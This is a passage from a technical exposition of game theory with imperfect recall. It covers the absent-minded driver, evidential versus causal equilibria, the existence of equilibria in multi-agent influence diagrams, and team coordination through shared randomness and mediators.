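- **Changing the shared rule node Π_D:** σ(d_1) · σ(d_2)
- **Changing only D_1:** σ(d_1) · π(d_2)
- **Changing only D_2:** π(d_1) · σ(d_2)

Let π exit with probability ⅓ and σ with probability r. Replacing π with σ at the rule node gives an expected payoff of 1 + 2r − 3r², which is highest at r = ⅓. Replacing it only at D_1 gives 2 − 2r, and replacing it only at D_2 gives ⅔ + 2r. Raising r lowers the payoff at D_1 by as much as it raises the payoff at D_2, so the agent can't expect to benefit when she can't tell which draw she is changing.

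The calculation that led to the paradox combines a change to the rule node with a change to a single decision, so it is equivalent to neither. If the driver is at the first junction, resetting the rule changes both draws. If she is at the second, she has already made one draw under the old rule, so resetting it changes only D_2.

Fox and colleagues cite the modified multi-selves approach to justify the driver's shared rule. They say she controls only her current action and doesn't know which junction she is facing, so she must have the same rule at both. But their definition of Nash equilibrium lets an agent replace its entire policy. For the driver, that means changing Π_D and therefore both draws, which she can do only before play.

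These two positions are compatible if the driver chooses a rule in advance and then follows it because she can't tell the junctions apart. That inability is enough to justify the shared node, whatever she controls on the road. If she could choose only her present action, the matching equilibrium would be weaker than Nash equilibrium.

An invented game shows the difference. An absent-minded agent goes left or right at two indistinguishable junctions and always reaches both. It gets 1 for going left twice, 3 for going right twice, and 0 otherwise. If it goes left with probability p, its expected payoff is

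p² + 3(1 − p)²

The best rule is to always go right. But always going left is stable, meaning that the agent can't gain by changing one action, because going right once would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0. Going left with probability ¾ is also stable, since each action is then worth ¾ if the agent draws its other action from the same rule. Always going right is the only Nash equilibrium. If we raise the payoff for always going right above 3, always going left stays stable, so a stable rule can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

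### Evidential and causal equilibria

Later work turned these two kinds of control into equilibrium concepts based on rival theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the outcome the agent should expect given that it takes that action. Since an absent-minded agent uses the same rule each time, its present choice is evidence about its other choices. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, so the agent treats its other choices as fixed.

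*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld et al., 2023) defines evidential and causal equilibria for one player. In an evidential equilibrium, the player can't gain by changing the distribution over actions at one information set, assuming it uses the new distribution every time it reaches that set. In a causal equilibrium, which follows the modified multi-selves approach, the player can't gain by changing its action on one visit to an information set, assuming it follows the old policy everywhere else, including on other visits to that set. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2024) extends both concepts to games with several players.

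In a mechanised graph where each decision has its own contexts and rules may be shared, the concepts allow these changes:

| Equilibrium | What an agent can change | What stays fixed | Stable rules in the left–right game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | All its decision rules | The other agents' policies | Always right |
| Evidential | One decision context in one rule, for every decision that uses it | The rest of the agent's policy and the other agents' policies | Always right |
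| Causal | One draw in one decision context | Everything else, including other draws from the same rule | Always right; always left; left with probability ¾ |

Nash, evidential and causal equilibria all give the driver an exit probability of ⅓. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) states that every Nash equilibrium is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one. Nash and evidential equilibria coincide if each player has only one information set, as in the driver's game and the left–right game. Evidential and causal equilibria coincide if no player is absent-minded.

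A forgetful agent can therefore get stuck with a suboptimal policy under either theory. For example, the taxi that remembers its price but forgets the quota can improve on its policy worth −1½ only by changing its pricing and reporting rules together. This makes the policy both an evidential and a causal equilibrium, but not a Nash equilibrium.

An agent with perfect recall can find the best plan by changing one choice at a time, provided that it also chooses well in contexts its current policy wouldn't reach. This method can fail when recall is imperfect. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues show that causal equilibria are exactly the policies that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for maximising expected utility before play. Under these conditions, no small shift in probabilities increases expected utility, to a first approximation. Every best plan satisfies them, but so can a merely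 local maximum or even a minimum, such as going left with probability ¾.

### Matching beliefs to decision theories

Each theory also needs a suitable way of assigning beliefs. The standard illustration is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters toss a fair coin and wake a sleeper once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. They erase her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? Thirders answer ⅓, because in the long run a third of all wakings follow heads. Halvers answer ½, the probability she gave heads before she went to sleep.

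Piccione and Rubinstein's original paper uses a game with the same structure to criticise halving. Each time she wakes, the sleeper can accept a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A halver who considers each bet separately expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But she accepts twice when the coin lands tails, so on average her policy loses ½ · 2 − ½ · 1.10 = $0.45.

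The argument no longer applies if the halver realises that accepting now means accepting at both wakings. Let the prize for heads be G dollars. Accepting every time is a good policy if ½G − ½ · 2 is positive, which requires G to be more than 2. The possible combinations give these results:

| Belief | How she treats the other waking | Expected gain from accepting | Accepts if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | Her choice there is fixed | ⅓G − ⅔ · 1 | G > 2 |
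| Halving | She makes the same choice there | ½G − ½ · 2 | G > 2 |
| Halving | Her choice there is fixed | ½G − ½ · 1 | G > 1 |
| Thirding | She makes the same choice there | ⅓G − ⅔ · 2 | G > 4 |

Only the first two rows match the best policy. Thirding already gives extra weight to tails because tails leads to two wakings, so a thirder who also counts both losses counts the second waking twice. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues therefore pair causal decision theory with a generalised form of thirding, and evidential decision theory with a generalised form of halving. With either pairing, the best advance plan is always an equilibrium.

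The driver's belief of 3/5 comes from thirding. A halver would divide the probability of each journey equally among the junctions it passes through, so her probability of being at the first junction would be ⅓ + ½ · ⅔ = ⅔. If she controlled only her present action, exiting would be worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so she would abandon the best plan. A thirder who assumes that she will follow the same rule at both junctions would also depart from the best plan. Commenters on Wei Dai's forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver* calculated that she would exit with probability about 0.47 if she recalculated her belief for each possible rule.

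### What the modeller has to assume

The Nash definition assumes that someone chooses the whole policy before play and the agent then carries it out. This suits a designer who writes one set of instructions for many decisions. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a content recommendation system that runs separately on many phones, which can't communicate during the day. The designer wants to try out different content, but a deterministic rule would show every user the same thing. A random rule chosen in advance avoids this, and the system doesn't need a belief about which phone it is running on.

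Wei Dai asks why the driver shouldn't also remember the best plan, or work it out again at each junction, and follow it. The post associates this answer with updateless decision theory, which in problems like this one amounts to choosing the policy that is best as judged before play. This is simpler than dividing the driver into selves, but Wei Dai finds it unsatisfying as an account of the driver's beliefs because it doesn't use the probability that she is at the first junction.

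Causal equilibrium suits team members who act separately and can't agree on a new plan. Each considers whether a different action would help, given what the others will do. The team may then be stuck with a poor policy, such as always going left. Evidential equilibrium avoids that outcome by treating all choices made in the same context as a single choice. This is most plausible for identical copies of a program, which respond in the same way to the same input. The copies still can't coordinate a change across different contexts, which is why the taxi remains stuck with a poor policy.

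If an agent can actually reset its later behaviour during play, as with the driver's replaceable program, the diagram should include the mechanism. It needs a variable for whether the driver accepts the replacement at the first junction, with an edge from it to what happens at the second. Her actions at the two junctions are then no longer independent draws from one rule.

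## Checking whether an equilibrium exists

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by replacing its whole policy. Some games have no Nash equilibrium if agents can use only behavioural policies, so a modeller should check that one exists before trying to compute it. The modeller can often tell from the mechanised graph. Whether an equilibrium exists depends on the class of policies allowed, because the class determines both what agents can play and what they can switch to.

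| Game | Equilibrium that must exist |
|---|---|
| No shared rules, and no cycle among all the agents' decision rules (sufficient information) | Pure |
| No shared rules, and no cycle among any one agent's decision rules (sufficient recall) | Behavioural |
| Any finite MAID | Mixed |
| Any finite MAID | Behavioural mixture |

Fox and colleagues state the guarantees for pure, behavioural and mixed policies. The guarantee for behavioural mixtures follows from a theorem about games with infinitely many strategies.

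A game that meets neither graphical condition may still have a behavioural equilibrium. For example, when the taxi remembers its price but forgets the quota, there is a cycle between its two rules, but the game has an equilibrium. Alice accepts only discounts, and the taxi offers them only when below the quota and reports "below" whenever it remembers offering one.

A game without an equilibrium must also have at least two agents. A single agent's expected utility is a continuous function of finitely many probabilities between 0 and 1, so it has a maximum. This is why the absent-minded driver has a best plan despite her poor memory.

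### Solving one rule at a time

If a game has sufficient information, the modeller can order the decision rules so that each one depends only on earlier ones. In the original taxi game, Alice's rule comes first, and she accepts only discounts. The taxi's best reply is then to offer a discount only below the quota.

At each step, one agent chooses the best action in each context. Some deterministic rule is always among the best, so the result is a pure profile.

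An agent with several decisions might still hope to gain by changing more than one rule. Suppose the modeller solved its rule π_1 before its rule π_2, and the agent considers switching to σ_1 and σ_2. With the other agents' policies fixed,

EU(σ_1, σ_2) ≤ EU(π_1, σ_2) ≤ EU(π_1, π_2)

The first inequality holds because the agent's second rule is irrelevant to its first, so π_1 remains optimal after the switch to σ_2. The second inequality holds because the modeller chose π_2 with π_1 already fixed. The same reasoning applies to any number of rules.

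For this to work, π_1 must be a good choice even in contexts that arise only after the other rules change. Hammond and colleagues ensure this by starting from a profile that gives every action positive probability.

### Nash's theorem and Kakutani's condition

Every finite MAID has a Nash equilibrium in mixed policies. A finite MAID has finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, so each agent has finitely many pure policies. Treating each pure policy as a single action turns the MAID into a finite one-shot game. John Nash proved in 1950 that every such game has an equilibrium if players can randomise over their actions.

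One way to prove this is to look for a fixed point. For any profile, collect all the profiles in which every agent gives a best response to the original one. A Nash equilibrium is a profile that belongs to its own collection. Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which Fox uses to explain the role of memory, guarantees that such a profile exists under these conditions:

- The set of possible profiles is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.
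- The set of best responses to each profile is non-empty and convex.
- If a sequence of profiles approaches a limit, and best responses to them also approach a limit, the second limit is a best response to the first.

Mixed policies meet the convexity condition because an agent's expected utility is a weighted average over its pure policies. If two mixed policies are both best responses, they have the same expected utility, and so does any average of them.

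With behavioural policies, we average the probabilities at each decision, and the average of two best responses may not be a best response. Suppose Alice plays heads half the time in forgetful Bob's game. "Heads both times" and "tails both times" are then best responses for Bob, each with an expected payoff of 0. As pairs of probabilities of heads, they are (1, 1) and (0, 0), and their average is (½, ½). Under this average policy, Bob makes two independent draws, which differ half the time. He forfeits whenever they differ, so his expected payoff falls to −½.

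This removes the guarantee of an equilibrium, but one may still exist. Even with perfect recall, an agent's set of best responses can be non-convex. Suppose an agent can stop and get 1, or continue and then choose between left, which pays 1, and right, which pays 0. Continuing and then choosing left is a best policy, and so is stopping with an unused plan to choose right. Averaging the two policies' probabilities at each decision makes the agent stop half the time and, when it continues, choose right half the time, so its expected payoff is only ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = ¾.

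Fox avoids this problem for agents with perfect recall by starting from a mixed equilibrium. By Kuhn's theorem, each mixed policy has an equivalent behavioural policy. If an agent could gain by switching to another behavioural policy, it could also have gained by switching to that policy's mixed equivalent, so the original mixed profile would not have been an equilibrium.

### Why sufficient recall is enough

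Kuhn's theorem can fail under sufficient recall, so proving that an equilibrium in behavioural policies exists requires a different argument. Fox attributes the result to Koller and Milch, whose method of solving games piece by piece always succeeds under sufficient recall.

One can also argue directly by giving each decision rule to a separate player who receives the original agent's payoffs. If no rules are shared, any play uses each rule only once, so expected utility is linear in each rule when the others are fixed. Each player's best responses therefore form a convex set, and Kakutani's theorem gives a profile in which changing any single rule doesn't help.

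It remains to show that no agent gains by changing several of its rules at once. If every action must have at least some small probability, then every context that can arise has positive probability. Under sufficient recall, the modeller can order each agent's rules so that later ones are irrelevant to earlier ones. The chain of inequalities from the pure case then shows that joint changes bring no gain. As the minimum probability shrinks to zero, a sequence of equilibria of these restricted games approaches a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

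Forgetful Bob's game shows where this argument needs sufficient recall. If Alice and Bob choose heads with probability ½ at every decision, Bob's expected payoff is −½. Changing only one of his rules doesn't help, because his moves still differ half the time. Changing both rules to "always heads" raises his expected payoff to 0. Each rule is relevant to the other, so the modeller can't put them in a suitable order.

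Fox's proof of a related result assumes that, under sufficient recall, each new piece of the game adds at most one decision per agent, which isn't always true. Suppose the worker in the job-market game sends two signals, the firm responds after each, and both remember everything they have seen. Both of the worker's decision rules then belong to the same piece. The firm's last decision depends on how it interprets the first signal, the second signal depends on that last decision, and the first signal depends on what the worker will do later. The argument with separate players works without Fox's assumption.

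### Forgetful Bob

Bob gets 1 if his two moves match each other and differ from Alice's, and −1 otherwise. Alice gets the opposite. If she always plays heads, Bob's only best response is tails both times, but then she would rather play tails. The same holds with heads and tails swapped. She must therefore randomise in any equilibrium, which is a best response only if heads and tails give her the same expected payoff.

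Let p be the probability that Bob submits heads and q the probability that he confirms heads. He wins with probability (1 − p)(1 − q) if Alice plays heads, and with probability pq if she plays tails. She is indifferent when

(1 − p)(1 − q) = pq, so p + q = 1

Bob then wins with probability p(1 − p), which is at most ¼. His expected payoff is therefore at most ¼ · 1 + ¾ · (−1) = −½.

But Bob can do better whatever Alice does. If she plays heads with probability h, he expects 1 − 2h from always playing heads and 2h − 1 from always playing tails. One of these is at least 0, so he would switch to it from any policy that leaves Alice indifferent. The game therefore has no equilibrium in behavioural policies.

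Alice can hold Bob to an expected payoff of at most 0 by tossing a fair coin, but Bob can guarantee himself only −½ without coordinating his moves. In a zero-sum game, these two values must be equal if an equilibrium exists, so there is none without coordination. With a mixed policy that chooses "heads both times" or "tails both times" with equal probability, Bob can guarantee himself 0, which makes the values equal and gives an equilibrium.

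Game theorists already knew that a game tree with imperfect recall may have no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies. Wichardt (2008) gave an example in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, point out that Tamer Başar and Geert Jan Olsder had noted the problem informally in 1999.

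For games with A-loss recall, where players forget only their own actions, *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) splits information sets just enough to restore perfect recall. The original game has a behavioural equilibrium if and only if the new game has one that prescribes the same behaviour at all information sets split from the same original set.

Forgetful Bob has A-loss recall, so we can apply this test to him. If he could remember what he submitted, he would have separate information sets on game day for heads and tails. In every equilibrium of this split game, he submits each side half the time and always confirms what he submitted. He therefore does opposite things in the two information sets, so the original game has no behavioural equilibrium. For imperfect recall in general, a split-game equilibrium with the same behaviour in the separated information sets still proves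 that a behavioural equilibrium exists, but some games have a behavioural equilibrium even though their split game has no equilibrium of this kind.

### Absent-minded Bob

Absent-minded Bob decides whether to turn over a coin showing heads, and decides again if he keeps heads. The game tree in Fox's thesis gives these payoffs, where p is the probability that he keeps heads each time he decides:

| Bob's choices | Probability | Bob's payoff if Alice plays heads | Bob's payoff if Alice plays tails |
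|---|---|---|---|
| Turn at once | 1 − p | 1 | −1 |
| Keep, then keep | p² | −1 | 1 |
| Keep, then turn | p(1 − p) | −2 | −2 |

As before, Alice can't use a pure policy in equilibrium. If she always plays heads, Bob will always turn the coin, and she will want to switch to tails. If she always plays tails, he will always keep heads, and she will want to switch back.

Alice is indifferent when Bob's coin is equally likely to end up heads or tails without a penalty:

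p² = 1 − p, so p = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618

The outcomes without a penalty then contribute nothing to Bob's expected payoff, because his wins and losses cancel. The penalty has probability p(1 − p) ≈ 0.236, so his expected payoff is about −2 · 0.236 ≈ −0.47. He can again secure at least 0 by always keeping heads or always turning the coin, whichever is better against Alice's policy. So there is no equilibrium in behavioural policies.

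Fox and colleagues use different figures in their published proof. They count "turn, then keep" as a forfeit, so they equate p² with (1 − p)² and get p = ½. In the explanation after the proof, they use a penalty of 10 instead of 2. Neither discrepancy affects the conclusion, because for any positive penalty c, Bob's expected payoff when Alice is indifferent is negative, at about −0.236c. With no penalty, however, the game would have a behavioural equilibrium in which Alice tosses a fair coin and Bob keeps heads with probability 0.618.

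Under a mixed policy, Bob chooses before play, with equal probability, between always keeping heads and always turning the coin. He never does one and then the other, so he avoids the penalty and can guarantee himself 0.

### A driver and a policeman

Lambert and colleagues extend the absent-minded driver's story to show the same problem without an explicit penalty. A policeman chasing the driver must choose whether to wait at the first exit or further along the highway. The driver is always caught at the second exit because it has a camera. If she escapes, she gets 1 and the policeman gets −1. If she is caught, both get 0.

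Suppose she continues with probability p at each exit, and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability q. Her expected payoff is

p² · q + (1 − p) · (1 − q)

If q is positive, this is strictly convex in p, so its graph curves upwards and its highest value on the interval from 0 to 1 is at one of the ends. If q is 0, her best choice is to exit immediately. Either way, only a pure policy can be a best response. But once she uses one, the policeman knows where to wait, and she would then want to do the opposite.

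The policeman is indifferent only if p² = 1 − p, the same equation as in Bob's game. The driver would then escape with probability 0.382, but she could escape with probability at least ½ by always exiting or always continuing.

Lambert and colleagues respond to examples like this by changing the equilibrium concept. They assume that each player controls only the present action, as in the modified multi-selves approach, and prove that every finite game then has an equilibrium.

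Such an equilibrium can be very bad for a player. In one such equilibrium of absent-minded Bob's game, Alice always plays tails and Bob always turns the coin, so Bob is certain to lose and gets −1. If he kept heads once, he would turn the coin at the next opportunity and get −2, so no single change helps him. But he would get 1 by always keeping heads, so this profile isn't a Nash equilibrium.

### Absent-minded agents pass the cycle test

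Absent-minded Bob has only one rule node, so he passes the test for sufficient recall, yet his game has no behavioural equilibrium. The proof that sufficient recall guarantees one fails here because he may use his rule twice in the same play. His expected utility therefore contains p² and p(1 − p), so it isn't linear in his rule, and giving the rule to a separate player doesn't make the set of best responses convex.

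The test for sufficient information has the same flaw. The original driver's game, with no policeman, has one agent and one decision rule, so it contains no cycles and the test would imply that a pure equilibrium exists. But when the driver can use behavioural policies, her only equilibrium is to exit with probability ⅓.

If two decisions share a rule but can never affect the same play, as in the example with one exit on each of two roads, the modeller can merge them into a single decision and then run the test. Otherwise, neither graphical guarantee applies.

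### When a mixed equilibrium isn't stable

Nash's theorem applies to absent-minded agents, but the equilibrium it guarantees is only stable against deviations to other mixed policies. The driver's only mixed equilibrium is to always continue, which gives her 1. If she can also randomise at the junctions, she will instead exit with probability ⅓ at each junction, which gives her 4/3.

This can't happen to an agent that isn't absent-minded, because it always has a pure policy that does at least as well as any behavioural one against fixed opponents. It doesn't happen to every absent-minded agent either. For example, if Alice tosses a fair coin, absent-minded Bob gets an expected utility of −2p(1 − p) from a behavioural policy, which is never more than the 0 he gets from his mixed policy.

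Behavioural mixtures solve the problem in general. In 1952, Irving Glicksberg extended Nash's result to games with infinitely many strategies. When strategies are finite lists of numbers, his theorem guarantees an equilibrium if players can randomise over their strategies, each player's set of strategies is closed and bounded, and payoffs change continuously with the strategies.

A behavioural policy is a finite list of probabilities. The set of these lists is closed and bounded, and expected utility is continuous because it is a polynomial in the probabilities. Glicksberg's theorem therefore gives an equilibrium in behavioural mixtures, which are probability distributions over behavioural policies. Behavioural mixtures include every other kind of policy, so an agent has no other deviations to consider.

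A game that combines two of the earlier examples needs this larger class. Suppose forgetful Bob finishes his game with Alice and then drives home past the absent-minded driver's two junctions. His payoff is the sum of his payoffs from the game and the drive.

- **Behavioural policies:** There is no equilibrium, because Bob can't coordinate the moves he submits and confirms.
- **Mixed policies:** He can coordinate his moves and always continue on the highway, for a total of 0 + 1 = 1. But he would gain by randomising at the junctions.
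- **Behavioural mixtures:** He tosses a coin beforehand to choose between heads both times and tails both times, and exits with probability ⅓ at each junction. Against Alice's fair coin, his total is 0 + 4/3, and he can't improve on either part.

### When no equilibrium is subgame perfect

A Nash equilibrium may rely on threats that an agent would never carry out. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, give this as a reason to use solution concepts that also cover situations that never arise in equilibrium. The simplest such concept is subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires a Nash equilibrium in every subgame.

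This stricter kind of equilibrium may not exist even in games that have a Nash equilibrium. Lambert and colleagues let the driver surrender before the chase, which gives both players a payoff of 0. If she flees, the policeman can either intercept her immediately, causing a crash that gives each of them a payoff of -1, or let the chase begin. In one Nash equilibrium, she surrenders because he plans to intercept her.

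But if she did flee, he would rather let the chase begin. Whatever exit probability she uses, he can choose a place to wait that gives him some chance of catching her, so his expected payoff is above −1. The chase has no behavioural equilibrium, so the part of the game that begins when she flees doesn't have one either.

If the players can use mixed policies, the chase has an equilibrium. Fox shows that even mixed policies aren't always enough in a MAID, because MAIDs can have more subgames than trees. To find a subgame, the modeller selects a set of variables that meets these conditions:

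- If a mechanism is relevant to a decision in the set, the set includes the variable that the mechanism governs.
- If a directed path connects two variables in the set, the set includes every variable along it.

Each assignment of values to the variables outside the set then defines a subgame. Fox proposes that any MAID with sufficient recall has a behavioural profile that is an equilibrium in every subgame that can arise.

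His counterexample for insufficient recall begins with a game adapted from Wichardt's. Agent 1 chooses A and then B without remembering A, and agent 2 chooses D_2. Each choice is 0 or 1. If A and B differ, agent 1 loses 2 to agent 2. If A and B are equal, agent 1 wins 1 from agent 2 when they match D_2 and loses 1 to agent 2 otherwise. As in forgetful Bob's game, there is no behavioural equilibrium. In the only mixed equilibrium, agent 1 chooses 0 both times or 1 both times with equal probability, and agent 2 chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability.

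Fox then adds two more agents. Agent 3 chooses D_3 and receives a payoff equal to D_3, so it prefers 1. A chance variable X copies A if D_3 is 1 and reverses it if D_3 is 0. Agent 4 observes only X and gets a payoff of 1 for guessing B correctly.

In the original graph, A and B are independent, so X provides no information about B. Agent 3's rule therefore seems irrelevant to agent 4's, and the modeller can form a subgame that leaves out D_3, with one version for each value of D_3.

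But agent 1's mixed policy makes A and B equal. If D_3 is 1, X equals B, and agent 4 should guess the value of X. If D_3 is 0, X is the opposite of B, and agent 4 should guess the opposite of X. Agent 4 doesn't observe D_3, so it must use the same policy in both subgames. No policy is optimal in both, so the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The game does have an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which agent 3 chooses 1 and agent 4 guesses the value of X. The trouble comes from looking for subgames before adding the correlation variable C that represents agent 1's mixed policy. With C in the graph, there is a path

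Π_D3 → D_3 → X ← A ← C → B → U_4

where U_4 is agent 4's utility. Observing X opens this path, so agent 3's rule is relevant to agent 4's after all. If the modeller adds C first, any subgame that contains agent 4's decision must also contain D_3. The Nash equilibrium is then subgame perfect in the enlarged graph.

The tree for this game doesn't have the same problem. Agent 4's information sets include both values of D_3, so no subgame can fix D_3 while leaving agent 4 to choose. The tree has no proper subgames, so the Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect.

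Other refinements also need care when recall is imperfect. Lambert and colleagues cite Jeffrey Kline's 2005 result that some sequential equilibria are then not Nash equilibria, although sequential equilibrium is meant to be the stricter concept.

### Memoryless policies in Markov games

In a Markov game, an agent with a memoryless policy sees only the current state. If the game has finitely many steps, an agent with a separate rule for each step lacks perfect recall but has sufficient recall. Observing the current state blocks every path from an earlier rule to the agent's later payoffs, so earlier rules are irrelevant to later ones. The game therefore has an equilibrium in memoryless behavioural policies.

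If the policy must also be stationary, the agent uses the same rule at every step and this guarantee no longer applies. Fox and colleagues cite work by Luca de Alfaro and Rupak Majumdar on a Markov game with infinitely many steps that has no equilibrium in memoryless, stationary policies. Infinite games fall outside the definition of a MAID, but Fox and colleagues attribute the failure to absent-mindedness, noting that a behavioural equilibrium is guaranteed if agents can choose a different rule at each step.

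Shared rules can't be the whole explanation, because A. M. Fink proved in 1964 that infinite Markov games with finitely many players, states and actions have stationary equilibria if players discount future payoffs. Against stationary opponents, returning to a state puts a player in the same position, so the same rule can be optimal each time. A stationary policy is optimal from every state if it uses only the best actions in each one, and averaging two such policies gives another optimal policy.

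De Alfaro and Majumdar study omega-regular games, in which winning depends on the whole infinite play. A small change in policy can then have a large effect. For example, if a player wins by eventually reaching a certain state and one action always leads there, a player who takes that action with probability 0.001 at each step is certain to win eventually, while one who takes it with probability 0 never wins. Payoffs are no longer continuous, so the limit of a sequence of best responses may not be a best response, and Kakutani's theorem may not apply even if the sets of best responses are convex.

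## Letting several agents share randomness

Forgetful Bob can match his moves with one coin toss, because both of his decisions can depend on it. Different people can coordinate their decisions in the same way if they agree beforehand on how to use the toss. If their goals differ, each of them also needs a reason to stick to the agreement.

### A team as one forgetful agent

Two bridge partners defending against a declarer want the same result, but they hold different cards and can't talk during play. In *Ex ante coordination in team games*, Farina, Celli and colleagues model such a team as a single player with imperfect recall. To draw this as a MAID, the modeller assigns both partners' decisions to one agent and leaves out a dotted edge wherever one partner doesn't know what the other saw or did. The agent then knows the first partner's cards when making that partner's decisions, but has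 forgotten them when making the second partner's.

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which chance picks a bit and shows it only to the first member of a team, who then publicly announces one bit. A coordinator who plans for the whole team knows chance's bit when the first member acts, but not when the second does. The paper also proves a converse for two-player zero-sum games with imperfect recall. Giving each of a player's information sets to a separate person, and dividing the player's payoff equally among them, produces a team game whose coordinator faces the original game.

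Researchers disagree about whether teams can be absent-minded. Fox and colleagues call a team absent-minded if a member doesn't know whether the others have already acted, whereas *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* describes team games as having no absent-mindedness. The answer depends on whether the members know which member they are. If they do, each can follow a separate rule, and the team is only forgetful. Two copies of one program that can't tell which of them is running have to share a rule, so together they are absent-minded.

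### When the team draws its seed

Fox combines several ways of randomising in one mechanised graph. Team A makes the decisions A_1, A_2 and A_3, and team B makes B_1, B_2 and B_3. A_1 and A_2 have deterministic rules and are coordinated by M_A, a correlation variable like the one a single agent uses for a mixed policy. The value of M_A is a random seed that team A draws before its members act. B_1 and B_2 share a rule node, so they draw separately from the same distribution. A_3 and B_3 each have their own rule node.

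As with a single agent, drawing a seed and then playing deterministically gives a mixed policy, randomising afresh at every decision gives a behavioural policy, and doing both gives a behavioural mixture.

Team members cannot use a shared seed to pass on what they learn after drawing it. Farina and colleagues illustrate this with an opponent who goes left or right. The first member sees the move and the second sees nothing. However they use their seed, the second member is just as likely to choose a given action after "left" as after "right". Suppose the team gets 2 if both members respond correctly and 0 otherwise. The first member can always respond correctly, but the second has to guess, so the team can guarantee an expected payoff of only 1. A private message during play would raise that to 2.

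Public actions can also carry information, and a shared seed can help hide it from an opponent. Suppose an opponent also hears the announcement in the game with the announced bit. The team can secretly toss a coin beforehand and agree that the first member will announce the true bit after heads and the opposite bit after tails. The second member can then decode the announcement, but the opponent learns nothing about the bit from it. If only the first member saw the coin, the second would learn nothing either.

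### Team-maxmin equilibrium

Some teams have no way to share a seed. Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, studied teams whose members have identical payoffs, face a single adversary and randomise independently. In a team-maxmin equilibrium, the members choose the strategies that give them the best guaranteed payoff:

max over x_1, …, x_k of min over y of u(x_1, …, x_k, y)

where x_1 to x_k are the members' separate strategies, y is the adversary's strategy, and u is the team's expected payoff.

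Farina and colleagues give a game in which a team does worse when its members randomize independently. An adversary secretly goes left or right. One team member then chooses A or B, and the other chooses C or D without seeing the first member's choice. The team gets 2 if the adversary goes left and the members choose A and C, or if the adversary goes right and they choose B and D. Otherwise it gets 0. This is forgetful Bob's game with new labels and 1 added to his payoffs.

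Members who randomise independently can therefore guarantee the team an expected payoff of at most ½, which they achieve by randomising evenly. If they instead toss one coin together and play A and C after heads, or B and D after tails, the team's expected payoff is 1 against either move.

Bob's game has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies, but the team's game does, because Bob can change both his rules at once and a team member can change only one. If the members and the adversary all randomise evenly, neither member can do better by changing their own rule alone.

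The game has a worse equilibrium, in which the members always play A and C and the adversary always goes right. The team gets 0, and one member switching to B or D would not help. Von Stengel and Koller proved that no equilibrium between independent members and the adversary gives the team more than a team-maxmin equilibrium does (*Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, 2023). All team-maxmin equilibria of a game therefore have the same value. In *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016), Basilico, Celli and colleagues state that a team-maxmin equilibrium always exists and is unique except in degenerate games. They suggest using it in security, where one organisation may control several resources that can't communicate.

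The lecture notes *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021) point out that the minmax theorem, which holds for ordinary zero-sum games, fails for teams without coordination. In the game above, the team can guarantee itself only ½, but it can get at least 1 if its members know the adversary's probabilities and choose the best reply to them. A shared coin raises the team's guarantee to 1.

The gain from coordination can be far larger than this. According to Farina and colleagues, coordination can multiply a team's payoff by a factor proportional to the number of leaves in the game tree. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) likewise finds that the worst-case loss from weaker forms of correlation grows without limit as trees get larger.

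Later work extends the original setting. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) proves that these equilibria exist in some games with infinitely many strategies. *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals) allows more than one adversary.

### A mediator for agents with different aims

Farina and colleagues note that team members need no incentive to follow a shared plan, since they can split the payoff. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) studies teams where this no longer holds, whose members face a common opponent but have different payoffs. A modeller can't treat such a team as one player, because there is no single payoff to maximise.

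Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, from 1974, applies to agents with any payoffs. A mediator draws a profile of pure policies from a distribution κ that everyone knows, and recommends to each agent its own part of the profile. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by disobeying while the others obey. For every agent i, every policy π^i that the mediator might recommend to it, and every alternative pure policy σ^i,

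Σ κ(π^i, π^−i) · EU^i(π^i, π^−i) ≥ Σ κ(π^i, π^−i) · EU^i(σ^i, π^−i)

where both sums run over the other agents' policies π^−i. The weights are the same on both sides because a recommendation to agent i tells it something about what the others will do, and disobeying doesn't change that.

In the MAID, the mediator is a new variable C with no parents, whose values are the pure policy profiles. Its mechanism K_C specifies the distribution κ. Fox and colleagues make C a chance variable because κ is fixed before play and no agent chooses it. By contrast, a single agent's correlation variable is a decision because the agent chooses the distribution to suit itself, and a team's seed is a decision for the same reason. The agents' original decisions remain decisions because each agent can ignore the mediator.

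Every Nash equilibrium in mixed policies is also a correlated equilibrium in which κ draws each agent's policy independently. Every finite MAID therefore has a correlated equilibrium, whatever the agents forget. But the definition rules out only profitable deviations to pure policies, so an absent-minded agent may still gain by randomising at each decision, as it may in a mixed equilibrium.

### Public and private recommendations

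In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose each gets 6 if they both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. In each of the two pure Nash equilibria, exactly one driver swerves. In a third equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability ⅔ and has an expected payoff of 14/3.

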